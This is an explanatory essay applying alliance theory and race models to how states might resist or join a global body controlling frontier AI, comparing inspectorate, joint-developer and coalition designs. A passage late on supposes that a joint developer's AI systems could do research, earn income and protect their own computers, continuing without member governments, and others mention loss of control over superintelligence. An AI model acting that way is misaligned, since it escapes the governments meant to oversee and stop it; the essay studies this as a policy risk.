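# Would states resist or join a global body that controls frontier AI?

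## What would states be choosing between?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Building one takes very large numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies in a few countries can afford. Since 2023, some researchers have proposed that an international body should decide who may build or run such systems. Most of them fear accidents or misuse with worldwide effects, or a race in which developers neglect safety to keep up with one another. Some officials have also shown interest. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which contains a draft treaty, cites UN Secretary-General António Guterres's support for an AI organisation similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

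No global body controls frontier AI today. If governments founded one, every state would have to decide how to deal with it. Scholars of international relations have long debated a similar decision. When one power grows strong or dangerous, other states can build up their strength and ally against it (balancing) or side with it (bandwagoning). Scholars developed this question for wars and alliances between states. Applying it to an international body takes some care, because the body would consist partly of the states that have to choose.

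### Three designs

What a state would have to hope for or fear depends on what kind of body governments set up.

An inspectorate would check and limit frontier AI without running any of its own. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an International AI Agency along these lines and an agreement on chips that borrows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). An inspectorate could inspect a state's data centres and declare the state in breach, but it would need other governments to respond.

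A joint developer would be an international project with sole permission to build frontier AI. The best-known version is the Multinational AGI Consortium, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), the consortium is a single secure facility, and a global moratorium bars everyone else from training models with more than a set amount of computing power. *Taking control* (2023) adopts this plan and also has the consortium spread the benefits of safe AI around the world and prevent others from developing AI illegally. A joint developer could leave a state with neither its own frontier AI nor access to the shared one. The Frontier AI Collaborative in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) is a milder version that would develop and distribute advanced systems in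 partnership with existing companies, for example by paying for access to theirs.

An enforcing coalition would be a few leading states that set limits and act against violators. It could act even against states that had not signed an agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a coalition whose members restrict their own research, verify one another's compliance, try to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, and use agreed enforcement measures if a "rogue actor" works towards superintelligence anyway.

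All three designs are hypothetical, and actual proposals mix them. MAGIC would need its members to monitor chips, which is a job for an inspectorate. The 2025 proposal for an International AI Agency also includes a joint project, but the United States would lead it with its allies, leaving most of the world outside.

One design could also turn into another. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a joint development project as one possible condition for ending an agreement to limit AI, with everyone outside the project still bound by the original restrictions. It acknowledges that the project could become powerful compared with any single signatory. The superintelligence agreement would likewise start with confidence-building and transparency and work up to full restrictions. A government that signed up to exchange information might therefore, some years later, have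 only a small stake in the world's only frontier developer. Before signing, it would have to judge how the body was likely to change as well as its initial form.

### Three definitions of the choice

Kenneth Waltz brought the word "bandwagoning" into the theory of alliances in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), and he defined it by strength alone. A state balances when it joins the weaker side and bandwagons when it joins the stronger one, as *Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller, 1994) summarises the definitions.

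In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Stephen Walt argued that states respond to threats, which depend on intentions, geography and offensive capability as well as power. By his definition, a state balances when it allies with others against the main threat, and bandwagons when it aligns with the state that poses the threat. In 1950, according to figures in *Testing theories of alliance formation* (1988), the United States produced about 40% of gross world product and the Soviet Union 13.5%. A West European government that allied with Washington against Moscow was therefore balancing by Walt's definition but bandwagoning by Waltz's, because it was joining the stronger side.

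Schweller looked instead at what a state wants. He argued that states balance to avoid losses and bandwagon to make gains, so only balancing requires a serious external threat. One of his examples of bandwagoning is Italy, which declared war on France in 1940 for reasons that had little to do with security from Germany. He classed giving in to pressure separately, as capitulation. He also stressed that some states mainly want to keep what they have, while others mainly want to acquire more.

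Suppose a middle-sized state joins a joint developer because it wants new medicines and a share of the computing power. It fears neither the body nor any neighbour.

- By Waltz's definition the state is bandwagoning, provided that the body is the stronger side. (If a great power stayed outside with a stronger AI programme of its own, the same signature would count as balancing.)
- By Schweller's definition it is bandwagoning as well, because it joined for gain.
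- Walt's definition does not cover the case at all. Both of his terms describe responses to a threat, and Schweller points out that a state without one can do neither.

The labels change again if the motive changes. A state might join the same body because it fears what happens to outsiders. Waltz and Walt would both call that bandwagoning, while Schweller would call it capitulation. Or it might join because a hostile neighbour is building frontier AI and it sees the body as protection. Walt would call that balancing, while Waltz would still call it bandwagoning if the body is the stronger side. Schweller would consider it closer to balancing, since the state is trying to keep what it has. An observer could not infer a state's motive from its membership alone.

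The choice of definition affects how common bandwagoning appears to be. Walt concluded that balancing is far more common. Schweller objects that Walt drew his cases from the Middle East and Southwest Asia after the Second World War, where every state constantly faced external threats, so the sample excluded states that align for profit. This objection matters a good deal for an AI body, because *Taking control* and the Frontier AI Collaborative both offer benefits to participants, and Walt's tally is little help in understanding governments that join for those benefits. It is still useful for governments that see the body as a danger, and Schweller grants that Walt's theory holds up fairly well as an account of how states respond to threats. Schweller's own evidence is a long series of episodes from European history, from the Italian wars of the 1490s to 1945. It shows that states often join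 the winning side for gain, but not how often they do so compared with balancing.

Bandwagoning is least confusing when defined broadly, as siding with the stronger or more threatening power, whether from fear or for gain. "Bandwagoning for profit" then refers to the case without a threat.

### Between resisting and joining

A government that dislikes the body might leave others to oppose it. Political scientists call this buck-passing and treat it as a standard alternative to balancing. Christensen and Snyder used it in *Chain gangs and passed bucks* to help explain European alliances before the two world wars. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), which tests the foreign-policy advice that language models give, includes it alongside bandwagoning. Buck-passing is hard to spot. Schweller asks whether Stalin, in his 1939 pact with Hitler, was bandwagoning to divert an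 attack or leaving France and Britain to balance against Germany, and he suggests that the two may amount to the same thing. If a small state quietly signed an AI agreement in the hope that Washington or Beijing would wreck it, it would also be hard to tell whether that state was bandwagoning or buck-passing.

Other states might be reluctant to join. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) examines "technological swing states", middle powers with real technical ability that sit between the American and Chinese camps. They can align with the United States, integrate into a bloc around China, or stay non-aligned. The paper's theory is that such states gain influence by mediating and certifying, because the great powers cannot credibly verify each other's AI capabilities or promises. If that is right, an effective inspectorate would remove much of the demand for their services. That gives them a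 reason to be wary of one, although they might equally offer to host it or supply the inspectors.

Hedging means cooperating with the body while insuring against it. For example, a member could keep a national laboratory running just below the permitted limit, or stockpile chips. This preserves the state's outside option, meaning whatever it could secure for itself without the body. Walt's original scheme left little room for hedging, since a threatened state either balanced or bandwagoned, but he later relaxed it. The review essay *Alliances, balance, and stability* (1991) notes that Walt later treated balancing and bandwagoning as ideal types and advised states to align with one side while staying on cordial terms with the other.

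Soft balancing is obstruction by diplomatic, legal or economic means, short of a military alliance. A state could dispute the body's legal authority, withhold funding, or refuse to sell it chipmaking equipment.

A state can also join in order to constrain the body from within. This is a form of institutional balancing, which means using an organisation's rules, or a rival organisation, to check another power. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* contains an example of how the rules might allow this. If the limits on AI can end only once a particular state has joined the common development project, that state has considerable influence over how long everyone else stays under the limits, because it can delay joining the project.

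China is already leading the formation of a rival organisation in AI governance, though it would have no power over frontier development. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) contrasts two approaches to membership. The OECD's principles, the Council of Europe's convention and the G7's code tie AI governance to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Chinese initiatives stress sovereignty, development and wider access, and accept weaker common values in order to gain more members. It is debatable whether WAICO is meant to counterbalance other powers, but it suggests that a government unhappy with one body's terms can offer other states different ones, and that many of them may prefer an organisation that requires less of them.

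Membership is therefore a poor measure of consent, because nearly every state could join the body and members could still strongly resist it in its council.

### Staying out, leaving and cheating

A state that refuses to join is staying out, whereas only a member can defect, either by withdrawing openly or by breaking the rules in secret. Which of these a member chooses may well depend on how much it needs the body. Open withdrawal suits a state with enough chips and engineers to continue alone, while a state that depends on what the body supplies has more reason to cheat in secret so that it keeps receiving those supplies.

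The consequences of staying out also depend on the design. An inspectorate created by an ordinary treaty has no rights over a state that did not sign. By contrast, MAGIC's moratorium would make advanced AI development illegal everywhere outside the consortium, and an enforcing coalition would impose its rules on outsiders as well as members. Under either of these last two designs, a government that declines to join gives up its vote and its share of the benefits but remains subject to the restrictions. This could push reluctant states into joining, but it could also convince them that the body is a threat.

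*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* distinguishes secret violations from open ones because methods for detecting secret violations do not prevent open ones. If a state breaks the rules openly, the coalition has to rely on denying it the technology and on enforcement. The proposal also describes how secret cheating, or the mere suspicion of it, might lead a state to leave openly. Its leaders might weigh the risk that someone else is secretly building superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. Even a loyal member with no objection to the body could leave for this reason.

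### What can count as evidence

Nobody can observe how states treat a body that does not exist, so every claim about it rests on something less direct.

Alliance theory offers general expectations and a large record of cases, but in those cases states were choosing between other states, often with war close at hand. Scholars dispute how widely the theory applies even to those choices. Levy and Thompson, in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, reject the common view that great powers almost always balance against the leading power, and they see no puzzle in the absence of a coalition against the United States after the Cold War. Walt advised looking at what states preferred to do as well as what they did, but a government that joins an enforcing coalition under pressure, with no real choice, reveals very little about its preferences.

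Historical parallels, especially nuclear ones, come closer to the subject. The IAEA and the NPT have both lasted more than half a century, which is decent evidence that many states will accept inspectors for a long time. But neither gave an international organisation a monopoly over the technology. The Atomic Development Authority, which American officials proposed after the Second World War and which is a model for some AI proposals, would have come nearer to a monopoly. Governments never set it up, so its history can help explain a refusal but can't show how states would have behaved once such an authority was running.

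The AI proposals are good evidence of what powers a global body might have, but weak evidence of how states would react, because most of the people who wrote them want the body to succeed and write on the assumption that enough governments will want it too.

The remaining evidence is what governments say and do now. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that existing international commitments on AI are non-binding soft law, that states keep the decisive role in negotiating and implementing them, and that only a few states take part actively and continuously. Joining such arrangements demands little of a government, so a long list of signatories does not show that the same governments would let inspectors into their data centres. Refusals may be stronger evidence, and the United States currently rejects global control of AI. But a government can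 reject global control in general without having had to consider a specific offer of membership or the consequences of refusing it.

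## Would such a body look like a threat?

If Walt's balance-of-threat theory is right, governments' reaction to a global AI body would depend on how dangerous it looked compared with everything else they feared.

### What makes a power threatening

Walt named four sources of threat:

- Aggregate power is the sum of a state's resources, such as its population, industry and armed forces.
- Geographic proximity matters because a nearby state can usually do more harm than a distant one.
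- Offensive capability is the ability to attack another state's territory or threaten its survival.
- Perceived aggressive intentions are what other governments believe a state wants to do with its power.

The two world wars show why Walt thought power alone did not fully explain how states choose allies. In the First World War, according to figures in *Testing theories of alliance formation*, Britain, France and Russia had 27.9% of the world's industrial production, while Germany and Austria had 19.2%. After Russia left the war and the United States joined it, the share held by Germany's opponents rose to 51.7%. In the Second World War, American, British and Soviet defence spending exceeded Germany's by about 4.5 to 1. If states always opposed the strongest side, these coalitions should never have grown so large. Walt argued that Germany's aggression made it more dangerous than its stronger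 opponents.

He did not offer a formula for combining the four sources. He admitted that a "balance of threats" would be difficult to measure, but added that the balance of power is too. So we can't use the theory to work out, for example, how much extra power an AI body could acquire before its good intentions stopped reassuring people.

Walt expected most threatened states to balance, but he thought bandwagoning became somewhat more likely when a state was weak, when it had no credible allies, or when the outcome of the conflict was already clear. A weak state adds little to a coalition and may suffer badly for joining the losing side.

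Many states could be in all three positions when dealing with an AI body. Few of them could build frontier AI, so their resistance would change little. If the United States and China both belonged to the body, a dissatisfied government would struggle to find an ally with AI comparable to the body's, but if either stayed out, it would be the obvious partner. Once a joint developer had a secure monopoly, other states might conclude that the contest was over.

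### How good is the evidence for the theory?

Walt's main evidence is a survey in *The Origins of Alliances* of 36 alliances formed in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979, which involved 86 decisions by individual governments. He concluded from it that balancing is far more common than bandwagoning. He also found that governments responded to threats more than to power alone. Many of these states were weak and some of their rulers were insecure, so the survey was a fair test of whether states bandwagon.

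What each government was responding to is a matter of interpretation, and other scholars have read the same region differently. *Unity in Action*, which uses factor analysis, a statistical technique, to find patterns of alignment, supports Walt's view that threat explains alliances better than power does, but disputes how useful his two categories are for describing what states did. One rival explanation is that the Arab alignments against Israel owed more to shared ideology than Walt allowed. If so, some governments might accept or reject an AI body mainly because of who else had joined it, with little thought about what it could do to them.

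In his 1988 article, Walt examined Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan, and again concluded that threat explained their alliances better than power did. Iran is the most interesting case for an AI body because it was weak, bordered a superpower, and had no firm promise of help. After the Second World War, Soviet troops stayed in Iran after British and American troops had left, and rebel governments controlled Azerbaijan and a Kurdish region in the north. For much of 1946, the prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, appeared to be giving in. He agreed to an oil deal with Moscow, tried to negotiate with the rebels, and brought three members of the communist Tudeh party into his cabinet.

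Walt considers these concessions largely tactical. Qavam had rejected a Soviet offer to leave only some of the occupied areas. The oil deal needed the approval of a parliament that was likely to refuse it, and later did. By September Qavam had decided that conciliation was failing. In October he and the Shah removed the Tudeh ministers, then prepared to retake Azerbaijan. They had repeatedly asked the American ambassador what help they could expect, but he could promise very little. Washington announced a sale of military equipment only after the Tudeh ministers had gone.

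This suggests that weak states with uncertain allies don't always submit, and that an early concession, such as a quick signature on an AI treaty, is poor evidence of what a government will do later. But Iran wasn't completely alone, and several historians think the ambassador's private encouragement was crucial. The Soviet Union also had troops on Iranian soil, and few governments would face such an obvious threat from an AI body, at least at first.

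Robert Kaufman challenged Walt's theory, Schweller recounts, by arguing that it should have easily explained Europe in the 1930s, because Hitler had given ample warning that he would lead a powerful and dissatisfied Germany into conflict. Yet the Western democracies appeased him and were slow to balance against Germany. Kaufman blamed the democratic process, which in his view delays and weakens balancing. Walt replied that Hitler's intentions were ambiguous until the Munich agreement of 1938, and that the democracies responded vigorously after Germany occupied the rest of the Czech lands in March 1939.

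Schweller finds this reply convincing, but it makes the theory harder to test, because anyone can explain a slow response by saying the threat wasn't yet clear. The reply also matters for an AI body, whose purposes would probably be ambiguous for years. Democracies might tolerate such a body for as long as they tolerated Germany. In 1939 they still had the industry to catch up, but states that had given up frontier AI might not be able to rebuild it in time.

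Deborah Larson objected that Walt could not explain why states in similar positions behave differently, with some strong states bandwagoning and some weak ones balancing. She focused on rulers and assumed that they mainly want to stay in power. A weak regime may gain from siding with a threatening power, which may then stop supporting rebels, provide money, and lend the regime some of its prestige.

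Schweller answered Larson using Walt's measures of power. Both Walt and Waltz count political cohesion or stability as part of a state's strength, so a country with an illegitimate government and feeble institutions is weak by their standards, and Walt's theory already predicts that it will probably bandwagon. This explains why weak regimes give in, but not why some weak states balance or some strong ones bandwagon. Larson had raised both of those cases too.

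Steven David's related idea of omnibalancing is that leaders of fragile states face threats from inside as well as outside, so they may appease a lesser enemy to deal with a greater one. Schweller thinks this fits Walt's general claim, since the leaders are still acting against whatever endangers them most. The difference between a country and its rulers could matter a good deal for an AI body. A president worried about a coup might accept inspectors whom the generals regard as spies, and both could be correctly judging the threat to themselves.

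### How the three designs compare

The table applies Walt's four sources of threat to the inspectorate, the joint developer and the enforcing coalition. The ratings are inferences from the powers the proposals would give each kind of body, and they would vary from state to state.

| Source of threat | Inspectorate | Joint developer | Enforcing coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate power | Low. It runs no frontier AI and needs other governments to act on its findings. | Low at first, later perhaps very high. It would begin as a single project and could end up with the world's only frontier AI. | High from the start. It can draw on its members' economies, armed forces and chip industries. |
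| Geographic proximity | High for members, because its inspectors work inside their data centres. Low for states outside the treaty. | Medium to high. Its buildings may be far away, but its systems could reach any country with an internet connection. | High. Its members can withhold chips at any distance, and some states will have a leading member next door. |
| Offensive capability | Low, unless inspectors pass secrets to a hostile government. | High if its AI is good at cyberattacks or weapons design. Lower if members can reliably keep it to civilian work. | High. It needs some means of stopping violators, including those that never joined. |
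| Perceived aggressive intentions | Low to medium. Its task is narrow, but governments may suspect it of spying. | Uncertain. Its founders may be peaceful, but someone else may control it later. | Low for close allies of the leading members, high for their rivals. |

The enforcing coalition looks most threatening when it is founded, at least to states on bad terms with its leaders. How threatening the joint developer looks could vary most widely, because it depends heavily on what its AI turns out to be capable of and who is in charge by then.

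Governments' statements about the body would not settle the ratings, because a state can gain from sounding afraid. According to a remark Walt quotes, a French director at the World Bank said early in the Cold War that the Communists were doing Europe a great service, since fear of them brought American help. A government could likewise exaggerate its fear of an AI body to get more votes in it or a larger share of the computing power.

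Proximity is the source of threat that changes most between armies and AI. Defense Priorities' *The balance of power* gives the usual reasoning that a state's ability to project power declines with distance, so its neighbours have more reason to fear it than faraway countries do. An army has to move its soldiers, fuel and ammunition to where it fights, but an AI system that could find software weaknesses for cyberattacks would be about as dangerous to a distant bank as to a nearby one. A refusal to sell the most advanced chips also works at any distance, because so few countries can make them.

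A state's dependence on foreign servers would therefore matter more than its location. A remote island whose tax office and hospitals run on such servers might be more exposed to the body than a neighbouring country with its own data centres and chips. Distance would still give some protection against airstrikes or troops, and a state could disconnect its most important systems from outside networks. But disconnecting is expensive, and the state would lose many of the benefits of using AI.

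An inspectorate would have little power of its own, but it would need to see things that governments prefer to hide. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) discusses a dilemma described by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Inspectors need to see enough to confirm that a state is obeying the rules, but the more they see, the more they may learn about its other weapons and plans. Coe and Vaynman think this is the main reason arms control agreements are so rare.

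The dilemma is worst when inspectors can't easily tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones, or when the technology is used throughout the economy and the armed forces. Katzke and Futerman concede that both are true of AI in general, and they don't expect arms control for it to succeed. They are more optimistic about superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. A project to build it would need enormous data centres that are hard to hide. Until someone succeeded, the project would also be separate from the rest of the economy. States could reduce the risk further by keeping the chips that train such systems away from the ones that run military AI.

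This reasoning suits a treaty that bans only superintelligence, but it suits an inspectorate for frontier AI less well. Companies and armed forces already use the most capable systems available, and a company may train its next model in the same buildings it uses to serve customers. Katzke and Futerman also acknowledge that inspection would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or get the same results with far fewer chips. Inspectors would then have to look in more places, including some with no connection to frontier AI.

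Walt's list does not include intrusion as a separate factor. Intrusion falls partly under proximity, because the inspectors are already inside the country, and partly under offensive capability, because an enemy could use what they learn. A state with a secret weapons programme could therefore find a weak inspectorate more alarming than a powerful joint developer on another continent.

### Joining out of fear of something worse

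High ratings in the table would not be enough to make a state resist. Walt pointed out in the 1988 article that his theory depends on how threats are distributed. If two states are equally powerful and one seems more aggressive, others tend to align against it. A government would therefore compare the body with what it expected to face if the body didn't exist or if the government didn't join.

A state that joins for protection against a hostile neighbour's AI project is still balancing against that neighbour, in Walt's terms, even if it dislikes foreign inspectors and suspects that a few great powers will dominate the body. It might vote for strict enforcement against its neighbour but resist every new power the body requested.

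Fear of losing control over AI fits the theory less well. Walt was writing about threats from other states, and no government is behind a laboratory accident. One could extend his idea, much as David extended it to domestic enemies, and say that states that join forces to prevent a disaster are balancing against it. But two bitter rivals might then count as allies against a common danger while each remained the other's main military threat. Alliance theory is of little help in predicting how long such a partnership would last.

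Katzke and Futerman argue that a fear of this kind ought to lead rivals to cooperate. For the sake of argument, they accept the two main assumptions behind the case for an American race to superintelligence: that the first state to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They then try to show that the same assumptions make racing a terrible idea.

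They first argue that if superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, China and Russia would have reason to see an American project as a threat to their existence, and might attack it before it was finished. Secrecy would not help much, because these rivals would keep pace if their spies could steal the results and would have more reason to attack if the spies failed.

Even without a war, the winner would have an AI system able to overpower a superpower's armed forces. If the winner lost control of it, no army could be expected to stop it. Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage is plausible only if AI improves extremely fast, since rivals could otherwise catch up or interfere. That speed would leave the least time to work out how to control the system.

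Finally, the few people in charge of a controlled superintelligence would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, and could use it for a coup. Under David's theory of omnibalancing, leaders respond to domestic threats as well as foreign ones, so a leader who feared that a national AI project might undermine the constitution could welcome an international limit on it, even with no foreign rival close behind.

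Katzke and Futerman conclude that superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does but to race if the other races. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. In their illustration, each state scores 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0.

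With these numbers, a state does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could work even if it were far from perfect. But the result depends heavily on what racing alone is worth. If it were worth 9 instead of 2, the chance would have to be more than one in two. If it were worth more than 10, the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. People who want to race think a decisive military advantage is worth a great deal, so they would probably say that 2 is too low.

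Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a rational state would race. In it, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it believes there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers as disastrous as losing control itself, whether or not China keeps control. A government concerned only with survival would then choose the 10% risk.

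In this example, joining would be safer than racing if membership reduced the danger from China's project from 20% to 4%. But if American officials also believed there was an 8% chance that the body would abuse its power just as disastrously, the total danger would be about 12%, and racing would look safer again. The body would therefore have to be good at restraining rivals while posing little danger itself, and the powers that help it restrain rivals are often the ones that make it look dangerous.

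The authors think a treaty might need little enforcement. If every government understood how dangerous a race was, none would want to break the agreement unless it thought others were doing so, and the prospect of war might be enough of a deterrent. On this view, an inspectorate could be sufficient and states would have less need for a threatening coalition. But that is a lot to ask of governments. One reckless leader, or one who thought the dangers were exaggerated, would be enough to make the other states want enforcement.

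The argument about war also counts against a joint developer. If China would have reason to fear an American superintelligence, it would have similar reason to fear one built by an international project that it did not belong to or could not influence. The project's international status would reassure its members more than anyone else.

### When would self-interest favour a pause?

Katzke and Futerman mostly assume that the dangers of a race outweigh its rewards. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) try to calculate how large the dangers would have to be to outweigh the rewards. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

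In their model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing. A pausing state takes every precaution. A racing state is faster, but if it wins there is a 15% chance that it loses control and ruins both sides. The 15% is a rough assumption because it is based on surveys of AI researchers, which vary widely.

The result also depends on four other quantities:

- The capability gap is how far one state is ahead of the other.
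- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where losing the race safely is as good as winning it, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- Technological uncertainty determines how far luck can overcome a lead.
- The cost of losing control compares the disaster with the prize. A safe win is worth 1 and a total defeat is worth 0, so a cost of 5 puts the disaster five times as far below defeat as victory is above it.

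If two states are equally capable and uncertainty is low, racing against a rival that has paused raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to about 82%. The state will pause only if the harm from losing control is great enough to outweigh this advantage. The formulas in the paper's appendix give the following minimum levels of harm for two equally capable states.

| Situation | Cost needed to pause if the rival pauses | Cost needed to pause even if the rival races |
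|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (0.7), low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first situation, if both governments put the cost below 1.6, each races whatever the other does, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. If both put it above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does, which they call Safe Harmony. In between, each wants to do what the other does. They call this the Trust world, and it matches Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. A trust dilemma is therefore possible in both papers, but in the newer one it arises only under certain conditions.

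An unequal contest can produce a fourth outcome, Subversion. Suppose the leader would have an 88% chance of winning if both sides paused, and both rate the harm from losing control at 2. The leader does best to pause, because it will probably win anyway, but the other state does best to race, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to about 38%. A country that is behind may therefore be the hardest to keep in an agreement, even if it understands the danger as well as the leader does.

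These outcomes call for different kinds of body. An inspectorate would help most in the Trust world, where each state would pause if it could be sure that the other would too. It would not help in Preemption, where each state would race even if it knew its rival had paused. A body would have to change the rewards there. A joint developer could reduce the winner's advantage by sharing what it built, and in the table a drop in that advantage from 1 to 0.7 halves the cost at which mutual restraint becomes possible. An enforcing coalition could instead make racing less likely to succeed, which might be the only way to restrain the weaker state in Subversion.

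More dangerous technology makes pausing together more attractive, but it also makes pausing alone much worse. In the model, skipping precautions makes a racing state both faster and riskier. If the risk of racing is 30% instead of 15%, two equal states will pause together once the cost reaches about 0.6, but neither will pause alone until it reaches about 21. A body that failed to detect cheating would therefore be very dangerous for its honest members.

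The model also uses "pause" in an unusual sense. When both states pause, one of them still wins the race, but does so safely. Most people would take a moratorium to mean that nobody builds superintelligence, at least for some years. A state with a large lead would give up more under that kind of agreement than it does in the model, so the thresholds in the table may overstate the leader's willingness to agree.

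Roussel and colleagues acknowledge several other simplifications. The states in their model act once, know how far ahead or behind they are, and behave as single rational actors with no elections or rival ministries. The race ends when one side builds superintelligence. The model has only two players, and Roussel and colleagues expect that a pause would be harder to sustain with more. It also has no international body, so no state in it has to worry about what such a body might do.

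They argue that governments are coming to see losing control of AI as more harmful. They cite warnings from leading scientists, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and the safety institutes that several governments then founded. In one of the polls, 61% of Americans thought that AI posed risks to humanity. This is reasonable evidence that concern has spread, but much weaker evidence that any government considers the harm great enough to pause, because signing a declaration or founding an institute doesn't require a state to give up its lead. American opponents of a moratorium object that it would give up that lead, citing Alibaba's plans to spend more than $53 billion on the way to superintelligence.

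Most governments would face a different comparison because they have no superintelligence project to pause. They would be choosing between a race that somebody else wins and a body that prevents that outcome. Joining could protect them from both a foreign victory and a disaster, and they would give up little that they could have built themselves. But this protection depends on who runs the body. A country that fears both Washington and Beijing could use a body led by one to balance against the other. If the two ran it together, the country would be asking the states it fears to protect it.

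## Whose intentions would states be judging?

In Walt's cases, it was usually clear whose intentions a government had to judge. Qavam, for example, had to guess what Stalin wanted. The intentions of a global AI body would be harder to judge, because it would have many member governments, a staff, and perhaps AI systems of its own.

This raises a serious objection to using alliance theory at all. Waltz and Walt wrote about rival states that had their own territory and armed forces and no authority above them. An international organisation normally has neither territory nor an army, and states can hardly form an alliance against something they jointly own. Members also have options that states facing Nazi Germany lacked, such as voting on the organisation's budget. If the objection is right, alliance theory can describe the rivalry between Washington and Beijing but does little to help predict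 how states would treat a body to which both belonged.

### Fear of the members and fear of the organisation

One reply is that an organisation is a tool of the states that control it, so a state that resisted it would be balancing against those states. If so, states should react differently to two bodies with identical treaties but different leaders. India might admit inspectors from a European-led body but turn away the same inspectors if China led it.

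*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* shows how much control a few members might have. The United States and China would be the first members of its governing Executive Council. The council could admit other powerful states, but the proposal keeps the number of governments that must approve a change small so that the rules can adapt quickly. It also gives special support to American and Chinese efforts to verify compliance independently. If Brazil joined, two foreign governments could decide what its researchers were allowed to do, partly based on intelligence they had gathered themselves. Brazilian officials would have good reason to worry more about what those two governments wanted than about the organisation's staff.

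This reply is weaker if the leading members disagree. If Washington and Beijing blocked each other in the council, neither government's aims would be a good guide to what the body did next, and its officials might make many of the decisions.

Another defence of the comparison is that states could come to fear the organisation itself. Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore argued in *Rules for the World* (2004) that international bureaucracies gain authority from their expertise and apparent neutrality, and sometimes use it in ways their member states never intended. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate in the UN's atomic negotiations in the 1940s, similarly warned that a proposed international owner of nuclear plants would lead to "arbitrary action by the control organ" in states' domestic affairs (quoted in Wu, 1972, *The Baruch Plan*).

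Most organisations can't act very independently of governments, because governments supply their money, staff and force. If every member stopped cooperating, an inspectorate would soon run out of money, and nobody would let its inspectors in. A joint developer in its early years would lose its engineers and its supply of chips. But if its AI systems could eventually do most of the research, earn an income and protect its computers, it might carry on without its members. States would then have reason to treat it as a power in its own right, and alliance theory would fit it much better than it fits the UN.

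The two fears call for opposite remedies. Close supervision by governments would stop the organisation from acting on its own, but would make it easier for the strongest governments to capture it. Independent officials would be harder for any one government to capture, but also harder for all of them together to stop.

### What members can do that outsiders cannot

In a 2008 article, Kai He, the political scientist who introduced the term "institutional balancing", distinguished inclusive balancing, in which states bring a rival into an organisation, from exclusive balancing, in which they keep it out. *The positive externalities of US–China institutional balancing in the Indo-Pacific* (He and Feng, 2025) argues that if the United States and China manage their competition through institutions, the international order may change more peacefully than in the past. But the paper also finds that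 the two countries are using military balancing at the same time. A government could therefore join an AI council while continuing to arm against the other members.

Members can resist from inside by voting against new powers, vetoing them or, sometimes, blocking appointments. The United States blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, and by December 2019 the body had too few judges to hear new cases. No other member could prevent this, and the United States did not have to leave the organization to do it.

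Members can also withhold money, as the United States did from UNESCO in 2011 after the organisation admitted Palestine, though UNESCO survived. An AI body might be harmed more by a member that withheld equipment, since the Netherlands is home to the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips.

Placing staff may matter more in AI than in most other fields. A government outside a joint developer could only guess what the developer was building, but a member with engineers on the training team might know, and might be able to steal or sabotage the work. Officials don't always serve only the organisation that employs them. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Governments that remember this will wonder whether AI inspectors also report to someone else.

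Finally, dissatisfied members can set up a rival body. China led the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which Britain and Germany joined despite American objections. China's AI organisation, WAICO, might one day play a similar role. But a rival to a joint developer would need frontier AI of its own, not just money, and very few states could supply that.

These methods partly answer the objection to using alliance theory. States can resist an organisation they belong to, but mostly by means that Walt did not study. The methods favour strong states, because hardly anyone would notice a small country's unpaid dues or vacant posts. The methods can also damage an honest body as much as a dangerous one.

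### How a leading power could win consent

G. John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) explains why a dominant state might accept limits on itself. He studied the settlements that followed major wars, especially those of 1815, 1919 and 1945. A victorious state can dominate the others, but doing so takes resources and its advantage will fade, so it may do better to build institutions that limit how it can use its power. Ikenberry calls this strategic restraint. In return, weaker states accept an order that will still benefit the leading state after its decline. They gain some influence over its decisions and some protection against both domination and abandonment. Ikenberry thinks democracies can make this bargain more easily, because foreigners can follow their debates and lobby their officials.

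His best example is American policy after 1945. A sceptic would say that West European governments were afraid of the Soviet army and would have accepted American leadership on much worse terms. The institutions also have limits. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq without the Security Council's authorisation and against the wishes of France and Germany, both NATO allies. The UN and NATO probably made the invasion more difficult, but they did not prevent it.

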